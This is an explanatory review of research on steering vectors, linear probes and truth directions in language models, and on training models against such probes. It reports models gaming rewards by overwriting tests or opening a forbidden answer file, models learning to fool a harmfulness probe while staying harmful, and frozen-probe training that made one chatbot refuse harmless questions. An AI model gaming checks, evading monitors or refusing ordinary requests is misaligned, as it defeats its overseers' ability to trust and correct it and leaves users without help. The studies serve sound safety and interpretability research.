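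Overall success was only 11% to 23%, depending on the model and the method. These figures appear to average over all the strengths, including useless ones, so a well-tuned vector should do better. But tuning is difficult because the best strength varied greatly between concepts and somewhat between prompts. For some concepts, a small increase in strength took outputs from lacking the concept to being incoherent.

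Surface features such as emojis and capital letters had the lowest success rates. One over-steered answer was only a string of emojis. A fixed vector pushes equally hard at every token, so it can't promote emojis at only some of them, which may partly explain the low success rates.

The first few tokens give a good indication of the outcome of steering. Fan and colleagues trained a classifier on the differences between steered and unsteered activations over the first six tokens. It scored about 0.7 out of 1 on new concepts and was best at recognising over-steering. A search guided by the classifier found a working strength for about 98% as many prompts as trying every strength did, while generating about 11% as much text.

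Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derived the shape of these curves for a simplified model and checked them on eleven real models. The probability that an output expresses the concept mostly follows an S-shaped curve as the steering strength α increases. The model's error in predicting ordinary text grows with α² near zero and levels off at higher strengths. At low strengths, doubling α roughly doubles the increase in the concept's probability but quadruples the increase in error, which favours gentle steering.

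The α² arises because training leaves a model near the minimum of its prediction error, where any small change makes its predictions slightly worse. Steering can still improve performance on some tasks. Braun reports that subtracting a sycophancy vector slightly improved one model's answers on a test of truthfulness.

The error levels off because each layer rescales activations to a standard size before using them. The table shows the vector (2, 0) from the earlier example applied to the activation (1, 4).

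| Strength α | Steered activation | Scaled to length one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 4) | (0.24, 0.97) |
| 1 | (3, 4) | (0.60, 0.80) |
| 10 | (21, 4) | (0.98, 0.19) |
| 100 | (201, 4) | (1.00, 0.02) |

At a strength of 100, almost nothing remains of the original activation, so the output depends only on the vector, not the prompt.

Steering at this extreme helps show what a vector contains. Taimeskhanov and colleagues list likely next words at a strength of 200. The words for the "evil" vector included "horrifying" and "murderous", and those for the "impolite" vector included "disrespectful" and "rude". People can use these words to describe evil or rudeness without being evil or rude. The words for the "apathetic" vector included "okay" and "whatnot", which an apathetic speaker might say, and those for the "lying" vector included "truth".

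As steering strength rises, the prediction of ordinary text degrades first. It worsens at any strength, but the early damage is small. Braun recounts that contrastive activation addition at strengths of 1 and −1 lowered scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, by only a couple of percentage points. Relevance also declines early. In AxBench, models followed instructions less well as the strength rose, whichever steering method was used.

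Fluency seems to last longer as steering gets stronger. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, the score for fluency and format stayed high for most targets while the concept grew stronger, and fell only when the steering strength α was large. *From Stories to Features* (2026) found that relevance and fluency declined as the concept became more prominent. The concept itself can eventually weaken too. At the earlier layers in AxBench, the concept rating rose and then fell, and some of the models in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' experiments ended up producing strings of punctuation.

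A probe can miss all of this. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) steered a model towards more complex reasoning. At a strength of 3 the model explained why differences in some data mattered. At 5 it wrote "It is important important to interpret interpret the data", while the complexity that the probe predicted kept rising. The arithmetic makes this unsurprising. For a probe with weights w at the steered layer,

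w · (h + αv) = w · h + α (w · v)

so if w · v is positive, the score rises with α whatever happens to the text.

### Is the concept or the vector at fault?

Braun concludes that steering fails when the model's representation of a behaviour is not close to a straight line, so no single vector can capture it. The seven prompt types are the main evidence, because richer prompts should have helped if poor examples were the problem. But all seven used the same sets of questions and the same layer, and either could still be causing the failures. Tan and colleagues found that the same behaviours tended to be steerable in both of their models, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Both models may represent the other behaviours nonlinearly, but they were also tested on the same questions, which could explain the correlation.

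Braun also found that linear classifiers could separate the positive and negative activations of poorly steerable behaviours almost completely, along directions other than the steering vector. This does not show that averaging missed a good direction, because Braun measured the separation on the same 1,000 activations used to fit each classifier. Each activation had 4,096 entries, and with fewer points than entries, a linear classifier can separate almost any labelling, even a random one.

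AxBench has better evidence that the problem is in the vectors. ReFT-r1 and the average difference used the same training examples and layers, and both added one fixed direction at test time. ReFT-r1 scored more than twice as high, so a better direction than the average difference existed for many concepts. Billa's "Paris" vector worked at layer 22 but not at layer 13, so the layer can also be the problem.

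These successes mostly involve topics and single words, while many of Braun's behaviours are attitudes, such as a willingness to manipulate people. Tan and colleagues suggest that an unsteerable behaviour may correspond to several separate behaviours inside the model, so one vector would fit poorly even if the examples were chosen carefully. Badly estimated directions and badly chosen layers probably explain most failures on topics and facts, but the cause of failures on attitudes is still unclear. Researchers could investigate it by training a single direction, as ReFT-r1 does, to produce one of Braun's least steerable behaviours. If nearly half of the inputs still moved the wrong way, the more likely cause would be relying on a single direction.

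## Could the direction track something other than the concept?

A direction can sort examples perfectly, or steer a model as intended, and still track something other than the concept. Texts that differ in the concept usually differ in other ways too, and several directions can fit the same labels.

### One set of labels, several directions

Suppose a model's activations have two entries. A true statement adds (1, 0) and a false one subtracts it, while formal wording adds (1, 1) and informal wording subtracts it. If every true statement in the data is formal and every false one is informal, the true statements have activations of (2, 1) and the false ones have activations of (−2, −1).

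The first entry minus the second measures only truth, and the second entry measures only formality. Both give 1 for the true statements and −1 for the false ones, so both sort the data perfectly. The difference between the two averages, (4, 2), also sorts the data perfectly, but it mixes truth with formality. The last two directions both score a true but informal statement, at (0, −1), as false.

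Real datasets have confounds like this. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan". Their truth correlated at 0.85 with the log probability that the language model LLaMA-2-70B gave them. A probe fitted to these statements could be tracking truth, probability or a close association between a city and a country. When the statements were negated, the correlation was −0.63, because the model expects "France" after "The city of Paris is not in", even though that makes the statement false. Probes fitted to both kinds of statement, so that such confounds partly cancelled, did better on other datasets.

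Even with balanced data, different methods can give different directions. Adding informal true statements, at (0, −1), and formal false ones, at (0, 1), balances the invented data. The average difference between true and false is now (2, 0), which is exactly how truth changes the activation. But the first entry is 0 for both of the new types, so this direction doesn't separate them. Logistic regression, a standard way to train a probe, gives (1, −1), which separates true from false across all four types. The two directions have a cosine of only 0.71, even though no confound is left.

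Behaviour doesn't identify a unique direction either. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five traits in two models and found that many geometrically different vectors had the same effect. This can happen if later layers ignore part of the activation, because changing that part of a steering vector then doesn't affect the output. So the fact that a vector steers well doesn't show what it represents.

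### Reading a concept and changing it

In the balanced example, the direction (1, −1) is better for reading truth, and (2, 0) is better for changing it. Adding (2, 0) to an informal false statement, at (−2, −1), gives (0, −1), an ordinary informal true statement. Adding (1, −1) instead gives (−1, −2), which also reads as true, but the second entry, which measures formality, drops from −1 to −2, lower than in any of the examples.

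Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, proved a general version of this for a language model's last layer. There the model compares its final activation h with a vector for each word, so that

log [ P("queen") / P("king") ] = h · (vector of "queen" − vector of "king")

The difference between the two word vectors is therefore the reading vector for gender. A vector that changes only gender must raise the gender reading and be perpendicular to the reading vectors of all concepts that can vary independently of gender, such as language or capitalization. In the example, (2, 0) meets this condition because it is perpendicular to (0, 1), the reading vector for formality.

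The changing vector is the reading vector multiplied by the inverse of the covariance matrix of all the word vectors. Many other matrices also meet the method's conditions, but this one worked well in LLaMA-2-7B. Adding the gender vector made "queen" more likely relative to "king" without affecting "King" relative to "king". After "Long live the", adding a large enough multiple of the vector made "queen" the most likely next word and removed "king" from the top five.

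Building directions from word pairs also avoids a confound that a trained probe can pick up. If the French texts in the training data were mostly about men, a probe for French could learn to respond to maleness. A pair like "king" and "roi" doesn't have this problem because both words refer to men and differ only in language.

Designers often have only a probe and want to steer with it. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) describe adding a probe's vector to an activation as a "type mismatch". They propose dual steering instead, which takes the average of the word vectors, weighted by each word's probability, and moves it along the probe's vector. The method then looks for an activation that produces the new average. They prove that, among all activations with the desired probe score, this one changes the output probabilities least, as measured by KL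 divergence.

The difference matters for CLIP as well as for language models. In an experiment on MetaCLIP-2, a recent version of CLIP, the embedding of "a photo of one cat" was steered towards "dog". The ordinary method temporarily made a picture of a cat and a dog the best match, while dual steering moved probability directly from pictures of cats to pictures of dogs. However, the guarantee that dual steering changes other concepts as little as possible assumes that the probe captures only the intended concept, so the method cannot repair a confounded probe. The experiments also cover only the last layer, while most steering is done in earlier layers.

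Marks and Tegmark compared the two kinds of direction at a middle layer of LLaMA-2-13B by trying to make the model label false statements about Spanish words as true. In the table, 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model labeled the false statements true as confidently as it did true ones.

| Data behind the direction | Logistic regression | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| City locations | 0.13 | 0.77 |
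| City locations, with and without "not" | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 |

The two kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so their accuracy did not reveal this gap. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the gap was much smaller for directions fitted to true and false statements.

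### A search for knowledge that found "Banana"

People can't label statements whose truth they don't know, so researchers have looked for a model's knowledge without labels. Contrast-consistent search, or CCS, turns each question into a pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It then trains a probe to give the two versions probabilities that add up to one, with one of them close to zero:

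loss = [p(yes) + p(no) − 1]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no property of a question can satisfy these conditions, although the hope was that few features other than the model's knowledge would. For example, a probe has a loss of exactly zero if it gives 1 to the "yes" version and 0 to the "no" version of every question with an even number of letters, and the reverse for every question with an odd number.

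The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, so Farquhar and colleagues tested this with movie reviews. The methods were supposed to find whether each review was positive, but the researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. In Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance. Two other label-free methods, which look for the largest variation or for clusters, instead detected which word had been added. CCS did so on many runs but not on others, depending only on the probe's random starting values.

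A more realistic distraction was a sentence giving the opinion of a character named Alice. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion regardless of the review. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes might only have detected whether the word Alice used matched the word in the answer. In a subtler test, the prompt explained that Alice always answers wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes reproduced her wrong answers on companies, while the other label-free methods mostly stayed accurate.

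Logistic regression with correct labels worked well throughout, so the activations still contained the right information. Without labels, the search finds whichever feature is most prominent, and a capable model may represent the beliefs of many characters as well as anything it treats as true itself. Labels remove that problem, but the direction can still track a confound, meaning some other feature that correlates with the labels in the examples.

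### Removing the direction but not the concept

A direction can also measure the right concept but contain only part of the information about it. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) examined a method for removing gender stereotypes from word vectors. The method finds a gender direction from pairs such as "he" and "she", then removes it from the vector of every word that isn't gendered by definition. Afterwards, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he".

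The stereotype was still easy to find after the removal. Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words that originally had the strongest gender associations and used an algorithm to sort their cleaned vectors into two clusters. The clusters matched the original associations for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the removal. A classifier trained on 1,000 cleaned words identified the associations of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy. "Nurse" remained close to "receptionist" and "caregiver", because removing one direction hardly changes the similarities between words.

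These tests used the most stereotyped words, which are the easiest to sort, so the figures would probably be lower for the whole vocabulary. But the tests still show that a score of zero along a direction does not mean the concept is gone. Gonen and Goldberg say that the gender direction measures a word's association with gender but does not determine it.

### Correct answers or probable answers?

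*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct challenge to naming directions after behaviours. It argues that directions for correctness, safety or social bias track the probability the model assigns to an answer.

An answer's basin contains all the ways the model could state it, and its basin mass is their total probability. If a model reaches the answer 12 through three solutions with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the mass of 12 is 0.6. For open questions, Yu and colleagues estimate the masses by sampling many solutions. For multiple-choice questions, they use the probabilities of the option letters and average over different orders of the options.

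The hypothesis is that two directions should work across questions. Before the model answers, one should show how concentrated the masses are, which Yu and colleagues measure as the sum of the squared masses. Masses of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give 0.46, while three equal masses give 0.33. After the model answers, the other direction should show that answer's mass. Linear probes for concentration put pairs of new questions in the right order 63% to 78% of the time, where chance is 50%.

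The second part is harder to test because correct answers usually have the most mass. Yu and colleagues therefore trained two correctness probes on pairs of a right and a wrong answer to the same question, with the right answer labelled as positive. They trained one probe only on pairs in which the right answer had much more mass, and the other only on pairs in which the wrong answer did. If the probes tracked correctness alone, they should be much the same.

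The experiment used four models and three question sets: ARC-Challenge (school science), BBQ (which tests whether models rely on stereotypes) and SafetyBench. The baseline chose the answer whose text had the highest average log probability per token. In all twelve combinations of model and question set, the probe trained on aligned pairs beat the baseline and the probe trained on conflicting pairs fell below it. The consistency is striking, although falling below this baseline is a weaker result than falling below chance.

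They also trained probes on pairs of wrong answers, labeled by which of the two had more mass. These probes never saw a correct answer in training. The table shows how often the probes chose the correct answer on ARC-Challenge, where random guessing is right 25% of the time.

| Model | Baseline | Probe trained on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.0% | 78.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.4% | 81.0% |
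| Gemma-3-4B | 55.6% | 69.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 65.4% | 83.3% |

The baseline makes the probes look better than they are. It scores each answer without showing the model the other options, whereas the masses come from the model's choices when it sees all the options. A fairer baseline would be how often the answer with the most mass is correct. The probes do show that a direction can select correct answers without any training on correctness.

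In the steering experiment, Yu and colleagues built a vector to make Gemma-3-4B favour correct answers, using the average difference between correct and wrong answers. They added it while the model scored a correct and a wrong answer to each new question. The answer that started with more probability mass gained more log probability, even when it was the wrong one.

That vector came only from questions on which the correct answer had more mass, so it confounded correctness with mass. A vector from balanced questions might have behaved differently. Vectors from aligned and conflicting questions pointed in nearly opposite directions when projected onto two dimensions, which suggests that mass dominates both, but they could still have a smaller correctness component in the other dimensions.

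Averaging the two vectors could reveal that component. Suppose the aligned vector is (3, 1) and the conflicting one is (−3, 1), where the first entry is mass and the second is correctness. Their average is (0, 1), which contains only correctness. If the average of the real vectors still steered towards correct answers on both kinds of question, the strong reading of the hypothesis would be wrong.

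The evidence covers models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and mostly uses fixed lists of answers. The main steering test used only one model. The result was weaker when a 3-billion-parameter model wrote out solutions to maths problems. The probe trained on aligned solutions chose a correct solution for 78.7% of the problems, compared with 70.7% for the probe trained on conflicting solutions. This difference is hard to interpret without knowing how often a randomly chosen solution was correct, but it is not a clear reversal.

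### Probable, or believed?

The conflicting pairs separate mass from correctness, but not from what the model believes is correct. If a model gives a wrong answer more mass than the right one, the ordinary explanation is that it believes the wrong answer, so a direction for "what the model believes" would also favour that answer. On these pairs, labelling the right answers as positive would train a probe to pick out answers that the model believes are wrong.

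The probes trained on wrong answers could also be tracking plausibility. When two wrong answers are compared, the one with more mass is usually more plausible to the model, and a direction for plausibility should pick out the right answer on most questions that the model can answer.

A direction that tracks belief could help a designer catch a model saying something it has reason to think false, but one that tracks only probability mass could not, because the lie would be the answer with the most mass. Neither direction can correct a model that sincerely believes a false answer.

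### Truth directions that transfer

The best evidence that some directions represent truth is that probes transfer between very different datasets. Marks and Tegmark fitted probes to comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and their "smaller than" versions. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, these probes were over 95% accurate on statements about Spanish words. Formality or a link between cities and countries is unlikely to explain this transfer.

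They also checked whether the probes might be detecting how probable the text was. They fitted new probes to nonfactual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. These probes did well on the Spanish statements, where truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95, but worse than chance on some datasets where the correlation was negative. The models must therefore represent something relevant to truth besides the probability of the text. This doesn't refute Yu and colleagues, because the probability of a sentence differs from the probability mass a model puts on an answer. A model can assign a high probability to the text "The city of Paris is not in France" and still answer "false" when asked whether it is true.

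The steering evidence is less decisive than the transfer evidence. Marks and Tegmark steered only on the Spanish statements, where truth and probability nearly coincide. The average difference in activations between likely and unlikely text steered the 13-billion-parameter model almost as well as the truth directions did, despite coming from data without truth labels. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) had already raised a model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, by shifting activations along directions fitted to truthful answers. This is good evidence that the directions have a causal effect, but raising the probability of answers the model already rates as plausible might improve accuracy similarly.

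Later, *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reported that probes for correct answers mostly failed to transfer to new tasks, and that most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5. "Orthogonal" may be too strong. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016, so a value of 0.4 would be evidence of a substantial shared component.

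*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that truth directions emerge in earlier layers for factual statements than for reasoning. A failure to transfer at one layer may therefore result more from the choice of layer than from how the model represents truth. The paper also found that a simple instruction to judge correctness changed the directions and how well they transferred.

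*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) describes an earlier finding that helps explain probe failures on negated statements. Truth was represented in two dimensions, one of which depended on whether the statement was affirmative or negated. A probe fitted only to affirmative statements can't separate the two dimensions.

General and specialised directions may both exist. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) extracted one general truth direction and fourteen domain-specific ones. Most of the domain-specific directions affected the model's truthfulness and steered it substantially better than the general one, though the general one may still be good enough for monitoring. This view is reasonable, but a confound could also be general or domain-specific.

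### Cases that would decide between the readings

Testing what a direction tracks requires false answers for which the possible interpretations make different predictions. They make the same predictions on ordinary questions, so more statements of the same kind won't settle which interpretation is right. In the table, "belief" means the answer the model would give to the same question with no special instructions.

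| False answer | Correctness | Basin mass | Model's belief | Common belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own mistake on an obscure question | low | high | high | low |
| A lie that the prompt tells the model to give | low | high | low | low |
| A popular myth that the model rejects | low | low | low | high |

Like the first row, Yu and colleagues' conflicting pairs cannot separate mass from belief. Popular myths are needed because Marks and Tegmark used only uncontroversial statements and acknowledge that their direction could track what is commonly believed.

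The second row is the most informative for detecting dishonesty. Lampinen and colleagues used an opposite-day conversation that comes close to this case, and their first "factuality" direction behaved there as a direction for basin mass would. But playing a role may change what the model treats as true within the conversation, so a fair test would measure belief separately, for example by asking the model to step out of the role.

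## What happens when a model is trained on a concept direction?

Training a model on a concept direction can reduce an unwanted behaviour that is hard to check any other way. It can also make the direction useless for monitoring, and this risk depends on which model's activations are used to compute the score.

### Two ways to lower a score

Suppose a designer penalises a language model with a probe for harmfulness. Training lowers the average penalty,

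average penalty = Σ P(text) × score(text)

where P(text) is the probability that the model writes a given text. Say it writes a harmful text with a score of 4 half the time, and a safe text with a score of 0 otherwise. The average is 2. Training could lower it to 0.4 by making the harmful text rarer, with a probability of 0.1. It could also leave the probability at 0.5 and change the activations so that the same harmful text scores only 0.8.

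In the frozen design, the probe scores each text using activations from a copy of the model saved before training. The copy never changes, so each text's score is fixed, and training can lower the average score only by changing what the model writes. In the live design, the probe uses activations from the model being trained, so training can also lower the average by changing the activations a given text produces.

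A model can often lower the penalty more easily by changing its activations than by changing the text it writes. Unwanted behaviour usually earns reward, for example when the model passes a test by cheating. The model loses that reward if it writes different text, but keeps it if only the activations change. If the training program also sends the gradient through the score, it directly computes which weight changes lower the score, but to change the text it has to sample outputs and compare them. The penalty falls in both cases, so the designer can't tell from the training curve which change occurred.

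A compromise is to read the live model but treat each score as a fixed number when updating the weights. Training then doesn't optimise the weights to lower the reading, although the reading can still drift. If the scores come from a frozen copy instead, the model can learn to write text that the copy scores wrongly, as in any over-optimisation.

### The gradient does most of the damage

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) compared these designs in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. They work at Goodfire, an interpretability company with an interest in showing that such training works.

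In one experiment, a model with 9 billion parameters had to reach a target number by arithmetic. Its instructions gave an interval containing the target and forbade it to open a file with the exact answer. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the share of attempts that opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Penalising a direction for this kind of cheating nearly eliminated it in every design, and the model solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles without the file. Penalising a random direction didn't help. (The target was always the lowest number in the interval, so the model may have learned that regularity instead of doing the arithmetic.)

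In the design where the gradient passed through the score, the original probe's accuracy at recognising forbidden actions fell from 98% to 57%, where chance is 50%. In the other designs it stayed between 87% and 90%. A new linear probe reached at least 97% in every case, so the activations still contained the information needed to recognise forbidden actions.

A second experiment trained two chatbots to be less harmful, with the score as the only reward. The table gives the results for Mistral-7B. Harmfulness runs from 0 to 1, and the last column shows how often the original probe scored a harmful answer above a safe one.

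| How the score entered training | Harmfulness | Safe questions answered | Original probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.70 | 91% | 0.87 |
| Live model, with gradient | 0.16 | 91% | 0.64 |
| Live model, no gradient | 0.01 | 72% | 0.84 |
| Frozen copy | 0.01 | 67% | 0.84 |

The version with the gradient also used a different kind of probe and a different loss, so the table doesn't isolate the gradient's effect. Two controls isolate it better. When Fel and colleagues used the same probe as a reward, without the gradient, its score stayed between 0.84 and 0.86. When they added a gradient penalty to a method that used the frozen copy, the original probe's score fell from 0.82 to 0.67. In these short runs, which used only one random seed, reading the live model did little harm as long as no gradient passed through the score.

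The frozen copy protected the probe, but the model refused many more harmless questions. With longer training, its answers became moralising passages or repeated refusals, which score low on harmfulness. The direction represented what to avoid, and nothing in the reward described a good answer.

### Rewarding a model for catching its own errors

*Features as Rewards*, also from Goodfire, used the frozen design to reduce hallucinations, false claims that a model presents as facts. Prasad and colleagues started with long answers that Google's Gemma-3-12B wrote to questions on subjects such as law, medicine and people's lives. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, used web search to check about 5 million claims in these answers and found 23% unsupported.

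Two probes learned to imitate this check. One marks where each claim begins and ends, and the other estimates the probability that the claim is false. If the estimate reaches 0.7, a separate prompt asks the model to maintain, retract or correct the claim. In one answer, the model wrote that the European Commission blocked a merger between Siemens and Alstom in 2005, then retracted the claim by writing that it was not aware of such a decision in that year. Gemini accepted the retraction because the Commission blocked the merger in 2019.

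Two more probes supply the reward, one for corrections and one for retractions. They were trained on more than 600,000 responses graded by Gemini, and during training they score responses using the activations of the frozen base model. Gemma also gives a written judgment of whether each response is readable and specific, and a response that fails gets a reward of zero or less. Retracting is easier than correcting, so rewards for retractions are capped at 0.65, and an adjustable penalty pushes the mix toward 60 corrections for every 40 retractions.

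The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, which the table breaks into its parts.

| Stage | False claims per answer | Share of the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model on its own | 15.8 | 10 points |
| With corrections placed in the text as it writes | 9.6 | 35 points |
| After crediting successful corrections and retractions | 7.4 | 13 points |

Most of the reduction came from the model making fewer false claims after its own corrections appeared in the text. Even without training, the model had 31% fewer hallucinations when it was given the same monitor and its own corrections were placed in the text. The trained model had about 57% fewer when it too wrote only one response per flagged claim, and 58% fewer when the best of 32 responses was chosen. Reinforcement learning therefore added about 26 percentage points.

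The total also counts retractions as successes, although withdrawing a false claim makes a model more honest without making it better informed. Of the false claims that the monitor caught, the model corrected 22% and properly retracted 36%.

### Did the model game the reward?

Prasad and colleagues looked for several kinds of reward hacking. A model could avoid false claims by making fewer claims, but the trained model made 63.4 per answer without corrections in the text, compared with 63.6 before training. In a blind comparison, Gemini preferred the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time, so their general quality had probably not fallen. Responses selected using the reward probes were equally good whether the probes were applied to the trained model or the base model, which suggests that training had not made the probes less reliable. The researchers checked more than 500 of Gemini's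 labels by hand, which matters because Gemini both labelled the training data and graded the results.

Their detailed results show one clear distortion. The model always earned zero reward for maintaining a claim, even a true one. Training reduced the share of wrongly flagged true claims that it maintained from about 38% to almost none. There was about one wrongly flagged true claim per answer, and the 58% figure is already net of this loss. The reward rules caused the distortion, not the probes, but a designer who looked only at the total would miss it.

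At first, training also led the model to favour retracting errors, which is easier than correcting them. After 60 steps, it properly retracted 50% of caught errors, up from 13%, and corrected 3%, down from 4%. By step 96, it retracted 21% and corrected 10%, probably because the adjustable penalty had reduced the net reward for retracting.

About 3% of the texts with inserted corrections went badly wrong. In one, the user had asked about a court case, and the model wrongly retracted the claim that the case existed. It then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had just written.

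### Penalising shortcuts in programming

A concept score can also correct a reward that a model has learned to cheat. Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, trained two models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on programming problems and let them overwrite the tests. The models tried this early on, but their solutions failed the tests they wrote. They went back to trying to solve the problems, rarely succeeded, and then learned to replace the tests with code that simply reported success.

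Wu and Tang built directions for shortcuts, deception and evaluation awareness (treating a task as a test) from pairs of sentences unrelated to programming. The shortcut score followed the rise in cheating most closely in both models. The deception score rose only slightly, and the evaluation-awareness score rose in only one model. Wu and Tang conclude that these models represent cheating mainly as opportunism. However, their shortcut sentences describe gaming a metric, for example by closing support tickets without fixing the problem. This closely resembles what the models were doing, so the choice of sentences could explain the ranking.

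They then used the shortcut score to lower the advantage of flagged answers, meaning how strongly training reinforces them. Let z be the number of standard deviations by which an answer's score exceeds the average for its group. In the more effective version, every answer with a positive z gets

new reward = reward × [1 − α / (1 + e^(−z))]

A successful cheat normally earns a reward of 3.5, and an honest attempt that runs but fails the tests earns 0.5. With α = 1 and z = 1, the cheat earns 0.94, which is still more than the honest failure. With α = 2, it earns −1.6, and even a cheat barely above the average earns almost nothing. This probably explains why 84% of one model's attempts were cheats at α = 1 but only 25% at α = 2.

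The table compares this method with steering against the shortcut direction while the model writes its training answers. "Solved" is the share of new problems the model solved when the tests were protected.

| Training | Phi-4-mini: cheated | Solved | Llama-3.2-3B: cheated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Steering | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
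| Lowered advantage | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| Tests protected throughout | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

Protecting the tests worked better than any penalty, but designers can do this only when they know about the weakness. The penalty compares answers within a group, so if every answer involves cheating, those with below-average scores keep their full reward. This may explain some of the remaining cheating.

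Wu and Tang computed the score from the live model and did not pass a gradient through it. They write that they read it at the last token of the prompt, but that would give every answer to a problem the same score, so they presumably mean the last token of the answer. The shortcut direction barely moved during ordinary training, with a cosine of at least 0.99 between its old and new versions. But they checked this only in models trained without the penalty, so it isn't evidence that the direction remains stable when a model is trained on it.

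Confounds can also grow during training. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that simple probes were highly sensitive to answer length, and answers became longer as training went on. The paper switched to a probe that learns which tokens matter most.

### Adding a trait to prevent it

Persona vectors are concept directions that developers can use in training without scoring anything. Researchers at Anthropic introduced them in 2025 as directions for character traits such as sycophancy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method builds each steering vector automatically from a written description of the trait. Developers can use the vector to monitor the trait, or subtract the vector while the model writes.

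In preventative steering, developers add the vector for an unwanted trait to the model's activations during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. This can stop the model from learning the trait. Suppose some training data would push the activations 3 units along the sycophancy vector. If the developer adds those 3 units, the data no longer pushes the weights in that direction, and the trait disappears when the developer removes the vector. If the developer adds only 2, training will change the weights to supply the remaining 1.

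In real models, preventative steering can leave much of the unwanted behavior in place. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on data that made 89% to 100% of their answers sycophantic or hallucinatory. Even at the highest strength, preventative steering left sycophancy at 28% to 76% and hallucination at 70% to 95%.

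Steering for hallucination also reduced the success rate of harmful requests on one benchmark from 91% to 6% in the largest model, a far bigger change than in hallucination itself. The fine-tuning data had probably weakened the model's refusals, and steering may have prevented some of that damage. Steering the same model for sycophancy raised compliance with unsafe prompts from 42% to 59% on one test but left it unchanged overall on another. General knowledge scores hardly moved, so they would not have revealed either effect. These results come from single runs, but they are a good reason to test for changes beyond the trait being steered.

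### Should designers train on these signals at all?

In 2025 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called training on interpretability signals "the most forbidden technique". The worry is that developers need interpretability tools to check whether training has worked. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda (2026) defends research on such training but considers this the strongest objection to it. A probe kept out of training acts as a held-out test, and training on it is like teaching students the exam questions.

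Suppose 20% of training runs produce a deceptive model, and a probe catches 90% of the deceptive models without ever flagging an honest one. A model that passes then has a 2.4% chance of being deceptive. If training on the probe leaves it able to catch only 10% of deceptive models, that chance rises to 18%. But training might also reduce deception. If only 2% of runs now produced a deceptive model, the chance would be 2% even with a useless probe, slightly lower than the original 2.4%. The designer would have no good way to find out whether training had reduced deception.

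The best evidence against training a model on a concept direction comes from experiments in which the model kept the unwanted behaviour or the probe became unreliable. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), some models trained against a probe learned to lower its score while keeping the unwanted behaviour. After Fel and colleagues trained Mistral for 400 updates with the gradient, the original probe scored harmful answers above safe ones only 30% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

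Supporters reply that developers can fit a new probe, which has usually worked. Fitting one requires labelled examples of the behaviour, though, and the tests mostly used text that the trained model hadn't written. These tests show that the model still represents familiar examples of harm or cheating, but a model that had learned a new way to cheat might produce text unlike those examples.

The case for training on a concept direction is strongest when no other check works. In an earlier version of *Features as Rewards*, training on Gemma's own written ratings made the model hallucinate more. When Prasad and colleagues used probes on the same model's activations to choose among 256 responses to each caught error, the chosen response properly corrected or retracted the error 34% of the time, compared with 22% when they chose by written ratings.

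Sycophancy can be even harder to find in the data. Fel and colleagues studied a set of preferred and rejected answers that made models trained on it more sycophantic, although a language model judged fewer than 1% of the answers to be sycophantic. Removing suspicious examples hardly helped. They then penalised the model for preferences that depended on a sycophancy direction. This kept sycophancy near its original level while preserving most of what the model learned from the data. The method worked in models with up to 32 billion parameters.

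Favourable evidence also comes from outside Goodfire. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, researchers in Zurich and Tübingen also kept refitting their probes as the model changed. A 14-billion-parameter model's score on a test of honesty under pressure rose from 0.47 to as much as 0.75, and new probes could still detect dishonesty almost perfectly. The results for harmfulness were stranger, in that the models rarely refused outright and one answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas.

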